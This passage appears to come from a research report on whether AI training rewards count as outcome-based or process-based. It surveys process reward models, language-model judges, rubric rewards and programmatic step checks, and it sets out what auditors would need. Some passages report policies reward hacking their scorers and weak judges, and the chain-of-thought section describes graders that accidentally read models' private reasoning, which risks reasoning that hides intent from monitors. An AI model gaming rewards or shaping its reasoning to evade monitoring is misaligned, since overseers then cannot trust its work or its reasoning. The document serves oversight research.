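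In one of Nikulkov's examples, the model scores a response that lists the first ten Fibonacci numbers but has 10 where 8 belongs. The score drops sharply at the 10, then partly recovers as the later numbers turn out right. A forecast of the final grade can recover like this, but a record of whether the list so far contains an error could not. Nikulkov points out that the scores capture the expected outcome, "not intrinsic prefix quality".

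### Finding errors and choosing answers

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares three sources of step labels. The team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, labelled the steps of 860,000 solutions by Monte Carlo estimation, with eight completions per step, and trained a scorer on the hard labels. They trained a second scorer on the same solutions, but had a large language model judge whether each step was correct. They trained a third on 264,000 human-labelled samples from PRM800K.

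They gave the scorers two tests. The first, ProcessBench, contains solutions to problems from four mathematics sets, ranging from grade school (GSM8K) to olympiad level (including Omni-MATH). Each solution is annotated with the position of its first wrong step, if it has one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of a scorer's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one, so a scorer that approves everything gets zero. In the second test, best of eight, a model writes eight solutions to a problem, the scorer picks one, and only the final answer counts.

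| Source of step labels | Finding errors, average F1 | GSM8K only | Omni-MATH only | Best of eight, % right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight completions per step | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 65.9 |
| Language-model judge, same solutions | 46.5 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 65.3 |
| Human labels, fewer solutions | 56.5 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 64.9 |

The three scorers rank in opposite orders on the first and last tests. This reversal is weak evidence, since one percentage point separates them at best of eight and all three did worse than a simple majority vote among the eight answers (66.2%). They differ much more at finding errors.

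Zhang and colleagues attribute the pattern to solutions that reach a right answer through bad reasoning, which they found more often on harder problems. Accepting such solutions improves a scorer's best-of-eight result. Given ProcessBench solutions of this kind, a scorer trained on the public Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 3.8% of them on average, compared with 38.2% for the one trained on human labels.

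Zhang and colleagues also looked at which step public process reward models score lowest. Developers usually combine a solution's step scores by multiplying them or taking the lowest, so one low score can give the whole solution a low score. Four public models gave their lowest score to the final step, which normally contains the answer, in more than 40% of responses. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a shift from assessing the process to assessing the outcome. A model that forecast success well would show a similar pattern on failed attempts, because the chance of success is lowest when the wrong answer appears.

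A related check distinguishes the kinds of labels by comparing ways to combine step scores. Scorers trained on labels from completions chose better answers when only the last step's score was used, while scorers trained on human or judge labels did better with the product of all the step scores or the lowest one. An auditor could run both checks on a finished scorer without access to its training data.

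In later tests, scorers trained on outcomes were again poor at finding errors. Implicit process reward models had beaten a Math-Shepherd-style scorer at choosing answers in Yuan and colleagues' experiments, but the two versions Nikulkov tested on ProcessBench got 43.2 and 42.8. Nikulkov's own scorer got 44.9. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) retrained older methods on a newer model with 4 billion parameters. An implicit scorer got 41.5, and a Monte Carlo method designed to cope with noisy labels got 61.7. The Monte Carlo method's score fell from 81.3 on GSM8K to 45.0 on Omni-MATH, and the same 4-billion-parameter model got 63.8 overall when simply asked to find the errors.

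Nikulkov's comparison also included a "step-labeled" model that scored 78.3. This model, from Zhang and colleagues, was much larger and is the best-known scorer trained on step labels. Its training data depended partly on final answers, because the team kept only the solutions on which a language-model judge agreed with the Monte Carlo labels, which are derived from final answers, about the location of the error. In a smaller trial, this filter kept about 40% of the solutions.

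### An outcome model that agreed with step labels

An older experiment seems to suggest the opposite. In 2022, Uesato and colleagues checked their outcome reward model's line-by-line predictions on 162 solutions containing 913 lines. The predictions matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched outcome labels, the kind the model was trained on, only 77% of the time.

Forecasting could account for part of this difference. If a solution goes wrong on line five, its outcome label is "wrong" on every line, including the four good ones. A model given only line one can't predict the later mistake, so it predicts success, which matches the human label for that line. But Uesato and colleagues found similar results on the final line alone, where there is nothing left to forecast. They suspect that recognising correct steps was easier for the model than working out the answer, and so it learned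 to check steps as a way of predicting outcomes.

They also measured how policies performed with each kind of feedback. In the table below, "wrong reasoning" is the share of solutions with a right answer that contain at least one wrong step.

| How the policy learned | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong reasoning, % | Wrong answer, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement on final answers | Majority vote | 19.8 | 23.5 |
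| Imitation of human solutions | Majority vote | 11.4 | 22.3 |
| Reinforcement on final answers | Outcome reward model | 12.4 | 16.6 |
| Reinforcement on the outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| Imitation, then outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 3.4 | 12.7 |
| Imitation, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 3.8 | 12.9 |

Imitating human solutions barely improved the answers but greatly improved the reasoning. More surprisingly, the third and fourth rows show that replacing the answer check with the outcome reward model cut reasoning errors by more than half, even though that model was trained on the same answer checks.

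The figures for reasoning are noisy. They come from 200 solutions per policy, and the 12.4% in the third row ranges from 2.1% to 22.8%, depending on whether one rater or both had to spot the error. The team also had only 1,560 solutions with human labels, so they started the process reward model from the trained outcome reward model and adjusted it. This shared starting point may explain some of the similarity in the last two rows.

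All of these solutions were to GSM8K problems, which largely reconciles the experiment with the Qwen study. On GSM8K, Zhang and colleagues' Monte Carlo scorer beat the one trained on human labels, though those labels came only from a harder set of problems. A wrong step in a short calculation seldom leads to the right answer by luck, so a step's correctness nearly coincides with its chance of leading to the right answer. The two diverge as problems get harder, and even on easier problems they may not agree. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) presents two case studies in which an outcome reward model's step scores fluctuated and tracked the errors poorly, although two cases are too few to show how common this is.

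### TIPS: step verdicts from a reward for the final verdict

Fan and colleagues set out to produce what Uesato and colleagues had found by accident. In their method, TIPS, a model reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons in writing, and gives a verdict on each step and then on the whole solution. The reward is 1 if the final verdict matches the known outcome and 0 otherwise. The reward calculation does not use the step verdicts.

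Training still changes the step verdicts, because GRPO, the algorithm that TIPS uses, applies the same advantage to every token of a response. A correct final verdict therefore also strengthens the reasoning and step verdicts that came before it. In one of the paper's examples, a solution evaluates 0 raised to an enormous power as 1, citing the rule that any positive number to the power 0 is 1. A model that checks the solution line by line finds that the rule applies to an exponent of 0, not a base of 0, and then rejects the answer. If careful checking leads to correct final verdicts more often than careless checking does, training on final verdicts will reinforce careful checking.

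Training on only 3,200 solutions labelled by outcome raised a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's F1 score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. Zhang and colleagues' much larger model scored 78.3, and GPT-5.4-Instruct scored 79.4 without special training, but OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. The same training raised the 4-billion-parameter model's best-of-eight score only from 72.8% to 73.3%.

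Fan and colleagues give a lower bound on how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps:

information about the steps ≥ A − B − C

A is the uncertainty about the outcome before the model starts reasoning, B is an allowance for errors in its final verdicts, and C is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew which steps were correct. The bound is useful when the outcome is hard to predict before reasoning, the final verdicts are accurate, and the correctness of the steps nearly determines the outcome. It applies to the information in the reasoning and does not guarantee that the model will report that information accurately in its step verdicts.

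Training improved a model's error-finding by 13.9 points when it reasoned before giving its verdicts, but by only 0.7 points when it did not. When training started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the accuracy of the final verdicts climbed quickly, while the F1 score for steps peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues suspect that this model had learned a shortcut to the outcome. A version of the same model first trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved on both measures. An auditor would find the same reward and the same source of labels in both runs, even though step-checking improved in one and was getting worse by the end of the other.

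### Outside mathematics

Uesato and colleagues warned against generalising from mathematics, where wrong steps usually reduce the chance of a right answer. In other domains, a step that nobody would approve of may improve the measured outcome, as when an assistant raises reported satisfaction by shifting its users' preferences. A scorer trained on reported satisfaction could learn to score that step highly, and its scores should then disagree with human step labels.

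TIPS gives the warning some support. On transcripts of models using tools, it raised the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model's accuracy in locating the first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%. Fan and colleagues point out that an agent can fail because it skipped a necessary action or gathered too little evidence, in which case there may be no clearly wrong step to find.

Results on human preferences are worse. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) tests models that write out criteria and verdicts before choosing the better of two responses. Rewarding only the final choice made the choices more accurate, but the criteria came to match those in human feedback less closely, and the verdicts on each criterion got worse. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) likewise reports that such models frequently choose the right response after an invalid critique. With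 only two responses to choose from, a model has a good chance of choosing the right one after a bad argument, and the reward then reinforces that argument.

The advantage of process reward models over outcome reward models is also less certain outside mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared the two on questions from 14 subjects, including law and medicine. Among scorers that output a number directly, the process version was better in mathematics but about equal to the outcome version across the wider range of subjects. A language model produced the step labels for these subjects, so noise in the labels may explain some of the result. *EngTrace* (2025) found that, in correct answers to engineering problems, three out of four errors flagged by the best process reward model were false alarms.

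### Outcome labels made from step judgements

Lightman and colleagues trained an outcome reward model on labels derived from step scores, the reverse of training a step scorer on outcome labels. They first trained a large process reward model on human step labels and used it to label solutions for smaller models. It marked a solution correct only if no step had more than a 20% predicted chance of being bad. They then trained one small outcome reward model on these labels, one per solution, and another on ordinary checks of the final answer.

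The first model was noticeably better than the second at picking a right answer from up to 500 attempts. A third small model, which learned from the large model's verdicts on individual steps, was better still. The same large model supplied the labels for the first and third models, so the third's advantage must come from labels that show where a solution went wrong.

The first small model has the format of an outcome reward, but its labels would reject the solution that reached 12 masks through "2 days in a day". Lightman and colleagues said it was unclear which of the two outcome-trained models was the better example of outcome supervision, a question a court would have to decide. They preferred the one with labels from the process reward model, because checking only final answers in mathematics accepts unusually many solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, but they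 invited readers to draw their own conclusions.

Final answers also influenced the human labels in PRM800K, affecting both which solutions people saw and how they judged them. The labellers could see the correct final answer, though not a model solution, and gave a step a positive label only if it made progress towards the solution. For most of the project, the team also selected solutions that had a wrong final answer but that their current process reward model rated highly. Some newer scorers use both human step labels and outcome labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) trains on PRM800K together with solutions labelled only by outcome, in a ratio of one to three. A rule based on label origin would need to specify how much outcome data a process-based signal can use.

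A step scorer can also be trained without anyone supplying step labels or correct answers. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models*, Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues (2026) place a plus or minus sign after each step of a solution and measure how probable a general-purpose language model finds those signs. They do this for several solutions at once, which improves the model's judgement, and train a scorer to find the most plausible position of the first error. When used to pick the best of eight solutions, the scorer achieved 60.1%, about the same as nine supervised scorers (60.0% to 60.8%).

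The unsupervised scorer was also harder to exploit. When Gadetsky and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on rewards from a comparable scorer built with human labels, the policy began reward hacking in fewer than 50 iterations. With the unsupervised scorer, the same policy completed training with no sign of hacking, although Qwen2.5-7B eventually hacked both scorers. The cause is still unclear, but human step labels evidently do not make a reward robust by themselves.

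### Three tests that disagree

A regulator could classify these scorers by the origin of their labels, the format of their scores or their measured behaviour. These criteria lead to different classifications even for well-documented models.

| Scorer | Label origin | Format of scores | Measured behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward model from 2022 | Final answers | One per line | Agrees more with step labels than with outcome labels, on grade-school problems |
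| Monte Carlo scorer | Final answers of completions | One per step | Finds errors in easy problems, misses most in hard ones |
| TIPS | Final answers | Verdict per step and overall | Finds errors very well in mathematics, less well in tool use |
| Small outcome reward model with labels from a process reward model | Human step labels, through a larger model | One per solution | Chooses answers better than a model trained on answer checks |
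| Unsupervised scorer | Another model's probabilities | One per step | Chooses answers about as well as supervised scorers |

Format is the least informative of the three. In *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026) trained a step scorer on final answers by assuming that a solution is wrong exactly when at least one of its steps is wrong. Their first version set the predicted chance that a solution was wrong equal to the highest chance of error at any step. It soon "degenerated into an ORM" (outcome reward model), with a meaningful score after the last step and trivial scores everywhere else, because the text up to the last step contains the whole solution, which is enough to predict the label. The team then replaced the maximum with a weighted average that gives every step some influence, and this version found errors better than earlier scorers trained on outcomes.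 Both versions used the same labels and output one score per step.

Classifying by label origin is more stable, but it puts TIPS in the same class as a scorer that relies only on the answer, and it has no obvious place for the unsupervised scorer. Classifying by measured behaviour would separate these cases, and it comes closest to describing the signal that a policy trained on the scores will receive. However, the result depends on the test, so a developer allowed to choose the test could often choose the class. For example, the Qwen team's Monte Carlo scorer would pass as a step checker on GSM8K, with an F1 score of 74.0, but fail on Omni-MATH, with 19.8.

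Even a perfect score for finding errors would not show whether the reward depends on consequences. A scorer can learn to check steps because correct steps predict good outcomes, as TIPS does. Where bad steps predict good outcomes, the same training would favour the bad steps.

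## Language-model judges

A language-model judge takes most of its instructions from a prompt in ordinary English, whereas a step scorer learns what to measure from its training labels. A developer can therefore switch the judge from grading answers to grading steps by rewriting one sentence of the prompt. A regulator who knows only that a company trains with a language-model judge can't determine whether the reward is outcome-based or process-based.

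### From a checklist to a number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained a small model on medical and scientific questions whose answers a program cannot easily check. For each question, a language model first wrote a rubric, a checklist of weighted items. The policy then wrote 16 responses, a judge (OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini) marked each response against the rubric, and GRPO turned the marks into advantages. In one version, the judge decides separately whether the response meets each item, and the reward is

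r = (total weight of the items met) / (total weight of all items)

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two "essential" items worth 1.0 each, one for using a particular formula and one for recommending about 150 units. Three "important" items, worth 0.7 each, cover the explanation, the calculation and the patient's data. An optional item is worth 0.3 and a warning about overcorrection is worth 0.9, for a total of 5.3. A response that gives only the correct dose earns 1/5.3, or 0.19, while one that meets every item except the dose earns 4.3/5.3, or 0.81.

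This reward is a single number at the end of the response, as outcome rewards usually are, but about four-fifths of it depends on the working and the explanation. Even so, its information comes largely from a final answer, because the model that wrote the rubric was given a reference answer and copied the dose and the formula into the checklist. A response that reached a safe dose by another route would lose marks.

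In a second version, the judge receives the whole rubric and returns one rating from 1 to 10. This version gave the best results overall, but it leaves no record of how much the dose affected the rating. To find out, an auditor would have to change the dose and run the judge again.

*A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which output a number directly, from generative ones, which write their verdict as text and can reason before giving it. In constitution-based feedback, developers write a list of principles and a language model uses them to compare responses. Developers can then train a reward model on its choices. The survey describes an early system from 2022 that combined a language model's judgements of harmlessness with people's judgements of helpfulness. A constitution can contain standards for both actions,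 such as "ask before deleting a file", and effects, such as "leave the user better off". A judge that applies both at once returns a signal that mixes the two.

Developers also combine several graders in one reward. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses a group of judges as the training signal. *G3PO* (Pronesti, Miculescu and colleagues, 2026) ranks the responses to a question by whether the final answer is right, breaks ties with a step scorer, and converts the ranks to advantages between +2 and −2. In the paper's example of six responses, the one with the highest step score has a wrong answer and gets −0.4, whereas ranking by step score alone would have given it +2. If all six answers were right, the step scores alone would decide the advantages, so the same code can train on outcomes for one question and on steps for another.

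### What decides the class

To classify a judge's reward, a regulator would need to know what material the judge receives, what the developer asks it, whether it has a reference answer, and what it was trained on.

A judge can grade only what it is given to read. *trajectory-judge* (2026) tests whether judges detect faults in an agent's conduct that leave its final reply unchanged. A judge given only the user's request and the reply cannot detect them, but the same model can when told to check each step. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) deliberately varies what the judge reads across three alternative rewards for training a critic, a model that writes feedback on another model's draft. In the first, the judge reads the feedback and rates qualities such as specificity and faithfulness, so the reward grades what the critic did. In the second, the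 judge compares the draft with the revision without reading the feedback, so the reward grades the feedback's effect. In the third, the judge reads everything, and the reward grades both.

Even when a language-model judge sees the same material, what it is asked to grade can change whether the reward signal is outcome-based or process-based. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) has two rubrics for multiple-choice questions, one that counts only the chosen option and one that rates the reasoning from 0 to 5. *MM-OPERA* (2025) applied an outcome prompt and a process prompt to the same 100 reasoning paths. Two models could both score 4 for their answers but 1.3 and 1.8 for their reasoning.

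A reference answer makes some judges easy to classify. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) prints its judge's full prompt. The judge receives the question, the known answer and the agent's final message, and marks the message correct if its leading answer matches the known one, however hedged, so it is an outcome judge by any definition. A reference answer is harder to spot when it was used to write the judge's rubric, and developers have good reason to write rubrics this way. On a benchmark of medical conversations, Gunjal and colleagues' model scored 35.9% after training with rubrics that a language model wrote from reference answers, compared with 32.0% when the rubrics were written without them and 34.8% when human experts wrote the rubrics.

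The judge's own training matters because a model prompted to judge steps may have learned to judge something else. Training a generative reward model only on whether it picks the right response can make its stated reasons worse. *EnGRICH* (2026) tries to prevent this by checking the reasons separately. A second model receives the critique with its final choice deleted and compares it with a list of points that a sound critique should cover. The distinction between process and outcome therefore applies to the judge's training as well. A rule could cover that training, but it may have used other judges, whose training would also need to be classified.

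### One coding attempt under four prompts

Suppose a model has to repair a program that rounds invoice totals incorrectly. It finds the rounding function and guesses at a fix without reading the code that calls the function. It runs the forty tests, and three fail. It then reads the rest of the code, corrects the fix and reruns the tests, which all pass.

A developer could give this attempt to one judge under any of four prompts. The marks below are invented but plausible.

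| Prompt | Material | Question | Mark | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result | Final code and test results | Does the program work now? | 10/10 for the attempt | Outcome-based |
| Whole log | Every action and its result, including the final tests | How good was the debugging, according to a rubric? | 7/10 for the attempt | Mixed: asks about steps, but consequence-dependent |
| Next step | The log up to a proposed action, without its result | Is this a sound thing to do next? | 3/10 for the guess | Process-based |
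| Forecast | The log up to a proposed action, without its result | How likely is the attempt to end with all tests passing? | 8/10 for the guess | A forecast of the outcome, given step by step |

The "whole log" prompt resembles the method in *SWE-TRACE* (2026), which trains coding agents with what it calls a process reward model. This model scores the completed attempt against a rubric on how the agent located, inspected, edited and tested the code. The score can differ between two attempts with the same test results, so it carries information about steps. But the judge reads the attempt after it has finished, so it may score a careless guess leniently if the log shows that the guess did no harm.

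The last two prompts differ by one sentence, but they lead the judge to score the guess very differently. A careful engineer would disapprove of editing before reading, but the guess barely lowers the chance of success because the tests will expose a mistake. If the developer rewards each step with the change in the forecast and replaces the last forecast with the real test result, the rewards add up to that result minus the first forecast, so the training is outcome-based. If the developer never uses the real result, the reward doesn't depend on actual consequences, and Farquhar and colleagues' definition would seem to allow it, since their overseer may predict what an action will do. A statute would have to specify whether a predicted outcome counts as an outcome.

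### Do judges defer to outcomes?

The "next step" prompt is process-based only if the judge follows it. A language model might instead judge the steps by their results, particularly if it can see the final answer or work it out. Uesato and colleagues warned that people might do the same.

Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) tested this in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* using mathematics problems with sound solutions. They kept the answer correct but deleted a premise from the problem, shuffled the steps, removed an essential step, or replaced the reasoning with a circular argument. Nine reasoning models and 195 people graded solutions from 0 to 3, with instructions and examples explaining that such flaws should lower the grade. A grade counted as accurate if it was 3 for a sound solution or below 3 for a flawed one.

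| | Solving the problems, % | Grading sound solutions, % | Grading flawed solutions with wrong answers, % | Grading flawed solutions with right answers, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.8 | 83.1 | 80.3 | 74.5 |
| Nine models | 94.7 or more | 90.5 or more | 97.4 or more | 25.2 to 83.4 |

OpenAI's older o1 had the lowest score in the last column and Claude Fable 5 the highest. Process reward models had similar trouble. The comparison somewhat favors people, who graded only grade-school problems, while the models also graded harder ones and did worse on them. People were also close to chance at noticing a missing step, and graders can reasonably differ over how much a solution may leave out. Even so, the models often passed flawed solutions with right answers and almost never passed those with wrong answers.

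The same team then ran the reverse experiment, changing the answers but not the steps. They collected flawed solutions that four open-weight models had accepted as valid and added 1 to each final answer. Between 50.5% and 87.3% of the verdicts flipped to "invalid", depending on the model, and the largest model flipped most often. The reasoning was equally flawed before the change, so a reliable judge of steps would have rejected it both times.

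These flip rates probably overstate the deference, because adding 1 to the answer also puts a new error in the last line. A judge that overlooked a missing step could still catch this new error by checking the steps. But the models' written reasoning also suggests deference. On many of the flawed solutions, the models solved the problem themselves and compared answers, and some invented justifications for steps they had noticed were odd. Another language model sorted these behaviours into categories, agreeing with human annotators 74% of the time.

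*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists this tendency as "fallacy oversight" in a catalogue of judges' biases. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) provides evidence from outside mathematics. It made three controlled changes to what judges of AI agents could see: whether the agent had succeeded, a reference solution, and the raw output of the agent's tools. Only knowledge of the outcome substantially changed how well the judges told attempts apart.

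Hiding everything that happened after a step prevents a judge from grading the step by its consequences, but it can also make the grades worse. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a judge scored the steps of an agent that had to heat a mug. When the judge saw only the log up to each step and the immediate feedback, it gave 0.20 to opening the microwave and 0.79 to putting an object down too early. The score for opening the microwave rose to 0.66 when the judge could also see the agent heat the mug, and to 0.76 with the full log. The higher score is more sensible because the agent had to open the microwave to heat the mug in it, but it depends on seeing what happened later. A stronger judge might have recognized the purpose of the step in advance. In *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value*, judges scored the process without knowing the outcome. Scores from a judge with 32 billion parameters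 helped to predict a hidden later consequence beyond what the outcome and the cost already revealed, while scores from four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters added nothing measurable.

Hiding the answer from the judge also fails when the judge can solve the problem. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that a model that cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably. If so, the judges that are best at grading steps can usually work out the answer, and a rule that forbade judges to know it would push developers towards weaker judges. A better test would change the answer, keep the steps the same, and measure how much the grades for those steps change.

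### Graders that saw private reasoning

Reasoning models write a chain of thought, or private reasoning, before their visible response. Developers and safety researchers read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. If the reward depends on the chain of thought, training may teach the model to write reasoning that the grader scores highly, which would make the text less useful as evidence.

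Anthropic stated in a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview that it does not train against any monitoring of chains of thought, with two exceptions. First, filters with access to this reasoning screened some training data based on earlier models' transcripts. Second, a technical error let reward code read the reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. In some of these cases, the code included preference models, which are learned graders. The affected tasks involved operating a computer's graphical interface, office work and a small set of science and mathematics problems. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic does not know whether the error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

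*Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes an earlier error that exposed the reasoning of Opus 4.6 to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples, mostly near the end of training. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not made clear internally whether it wanted to avoid this.

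That article praised OpenAI for seemingly keeping its models' reasoning away from the reward. OpenAI later scanned its past training runs with an automatic detector and found that it had made the same mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the affected grader scored 1.5% of the attempts in GPT-5.4 Thinking's training. OpenAI found no easily measured effect on the grader's rewards, and its measure of how well the reasoning reveals a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant. The reviewer said this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern, but pointed out that a training run can be so large that an effect too small to measure in the grader still changes the model.

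These cases matter for classification because a grader's score may not depend on everything the grader can read. A definition based on inputs would have put the affected OpenAI episodes in a different class from the rest, but one based on measured influence might not have. The cases also show that it is risky to favour process-based rewards without defining "process". Private reasoning is the most detailed record of a model's steps, so a developer could comply with such a rule by grading that reasoning, which would damage a safeguard. A rule could avoid this by limiting "steps" to actions and visible output.

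### What an auditor would need

The accidental cases show that an auditor needs the exact text the judge received, with the template filled in, and not just the template. Redwood Research suggests inspecting 100 random samples. The chance of catching at least one instance of an error is over 99.9% if it affects 8% of episodes, 78% if it affects 1.5%, and 1% if it affects 0.01%. Redwood Research also suggests altering the private reasoning in many attempts, leaving the rest of each attempt unchanged, and checking whether the reward moves by more than its normal random variation. An auditor could do the same with the final answer or a single step to measure what the reward responds to without relying on anyone's description of it.

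Some judges also gather their own material. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) describes judges that open files, retrieve documents or examine the state of the system before reaching a verdict. A judge told to grade one edit might run the program and learn whether the edit worked. The auditor would then need a log of everything the judge looked up.

The judge's version matters because the same rubric can produce different rewards under different judges. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared possible judges with the majority vote of three stronger models on medical responses. One judge agreed with the majority on 92.1% of rubric items and another on 61.9%. In 37.1% of its decisions, the second judge gave credit where the majority did not. If a judge accepts nearly everything, even a rubric full of items about careful reasoning does little to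 reward it.

Developers may be unable to obtain the judge's training data, because many of them use other companies' models. Gunjal and colleagues at Scale AI, for example, used a judge made by OpenAI. These developers can hand over prompts, rubrics and logs, but usually can't say whether the judge was trained on final answers or on judgements of steps. If a definition depended on this, many developers could not apply it to their own training.

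All of these facts can also change during training. Editing one sentence would turn the "next step" prompt into the "forecast" prompt, and changing one line of code could add the result of each action to what the judge reads. Sometimes the change is automatic. In *RuACT* (2026), when every response to a question passes a rubric item, the item no longer helps training, so a model proposes finer items to go with it. The software keeps up to three that some of the current responses pass and others fail. It could therefore add items about the working to an item about the final answer, without anyone deciding to change the class of the reward.

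A rule that froze the judge at the start of training would prevent this, but it would also stop developers from fixing a judge that the policy had learned to exploit. In a medical run with a weak judge, Mahmoud and colleagues found that the share of newly earned rubric credit that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. A developer who noticed such a rise should change the judge or the rubric at once. The classification would therefore have to apply to each version of the reward, with a dated record of every change and of the episodes each version graded. Anthropic's report shows that developers can keep track at this level of detail. It describes a group of training tasks, added to discourage destructive shortcuts and similar behaviour, that reward the model only for avoiding the behaviour, not for completing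 the task.

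## Checkable rewards on intermediate steps

A program that checks a step avoids many of the auditing problems of a language-model judge, because it applies the same code every time and an auditor can read and rerun that code. Step rewards computed by a program therefore look like good candidates for a legal category of process-based rewards. But a program can check whether a step has reached a sub-goal, meaning an intermediate result on the way to the final one, instead of whether the step follows a rule.

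| Setting | Rule check | Sub-goal check |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | The inference is valid | The inference settles one of the remaining goals |
| Programming | The code compiles | A test that used to fail now passes |
| Tool use | The request has the right format | The tool returns the needed information |
| Long task | The action is allowed | The agent has picked up the right object |

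A sub-goal check is an outcome reward for a shorter task, because it tests the state of the task after an intermediate step rather than after the last one. If an agent sends a correctly formatted request to an online calendar whose server is down, the request passes the rule check but fails the sub-goal check. Some training methods use both. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes StepTool, which rewards each step for the success of its tool call and for its contribution to the task.

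### Proofs, programs and milestones

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematical proofs written in a formal language. Each proof is a sequence of commands called tactics. Lean can accept a tactic as sound even if it does not help to finish the proof, so acceptance is a rule check. In *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, Kim and Yun (2026) turned this feedback into rewards. If the whole proof passes, every tactic earns 1. If the proof fails, the tactics before the first error earn −0.05, and the faulty tactic and all later ones earn −0.1.

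Most of this reward depends on the outcome. A sound tactic earns 1.05 more in a successful proof than in a failed one, but only 0.05 more than a faulty tactic in the same failed proof. Kim and Yun also tested giving sound and faulty tactics the same penalty, so that the rewards no longer depended on which tactics Lean had accepted. Success rates on two benchmarks changed by at most one percentage point, rising in one comparison and falling in three. The method passes no credit back from later tactics to earlier ones, but this does little to shorten the credit horizon, because each tactic's reward already depends on whether the whole proof passes.

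Lean also reports how many goals remain after each tactic, so a model can be rewarded for reducing that number. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tested such a reward and found that it did slightly worse than one based only on success or failure.

In programming, software can run the tests on every draft. *Reasoning Through Execution* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) uses the results to guide a model's search for a solution, without training the model. Each draft gets an outcome reward, based on its test results and other measurements of the code, and a process reward, based on the model's own critique. The paper therefore classes the tests as "outcome" even though they run at every step. Among training methods, o1-Coder combines test results with scores from a process reward model. Posterior GRPO, as *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes it, rewards good reasoning only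 when the final program is correct, so its process reward depends on the outcome.

Milestone rewards are given for reaching sub-goals in long tasks. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. Their software detects milestones, such as picking up or heating an object, and cuts each attempt into segments at these points. Every action in a segment that reaches its milestone earns a reward, which shrinks by 5% for each turn between the action and the milestone. Training also uses the final result of the attempt.

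The model completed 91.4% of tasks after this training, compared with 72.8% after training on final results alone. Without a reward for the final result, it completed 23.4%. Wang and colleagues explain that rewarding segments alone can reinforce actions that reach a milestone but cause the task to fail later. On WebShop, a simulated online shop where milestones match success more closely, removing the final-result reward lowered the success rate only from 75.6% to 67.9%.

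Milestones can come from outcome data. *MileGPO* (2026) infers them from the final rewards of the model's own attempts, without outside labels. These milestones are sub-goal checks whose labels come from the final result.

### Step checks that look ahead

Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning*, trained a model on three puzzle games in which a solver grades each move. A move that the solver prefers earns +1, other acceptable moves earn 0, and invalid moves earn −1. The credit horizon is a single move (γ = 0). The reward has the same format in every game, but the solvers use different information:

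- In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto targets, the solver searches ahead for the shortest solutions and prefers any move that begins one. The reward uses simulated consequences.
- In Sudoku, the solver knows the finished grid. A digit that breaks no visible rule but differs from the solution earns −1, so the reward uses the final answer.
- In Minesweeper, the solver sees only what the player sees and calculates the chance of a mine under each square. If no safe move exists, the least risky guess earns +1 even if it hits a mine. The reward judges the move in foresight.

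A rule that allowed any programmatic check with a one-move horizon would allow all three. But the Sokoban reward trains the model to make the first move of a long plan, because the solver has already done the planning. Klassen's ideal potential has the same effect.

The model solved 28.4% of Sokoban puzzles after this training, compared with 12.2% after training on outcomes. The gains were larger in Sudoku (80.6% against 29.0%) and Minesweeper (32.6% against 4.2%). The reward may not account for all of these gains, because the software also tried four moves at each turn and continued from one of the best, and the two methods used different amounts of computation.

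An earlier version of the method used a program to grade tic-tac-toe moves by simulating the rest of the game. Grades produced this way are estimates, even though a program computes them. Yuan and colleagues report that with only 100 simulations per move, the grades were poor enough to make the model worse.

### Checking a medical assessment

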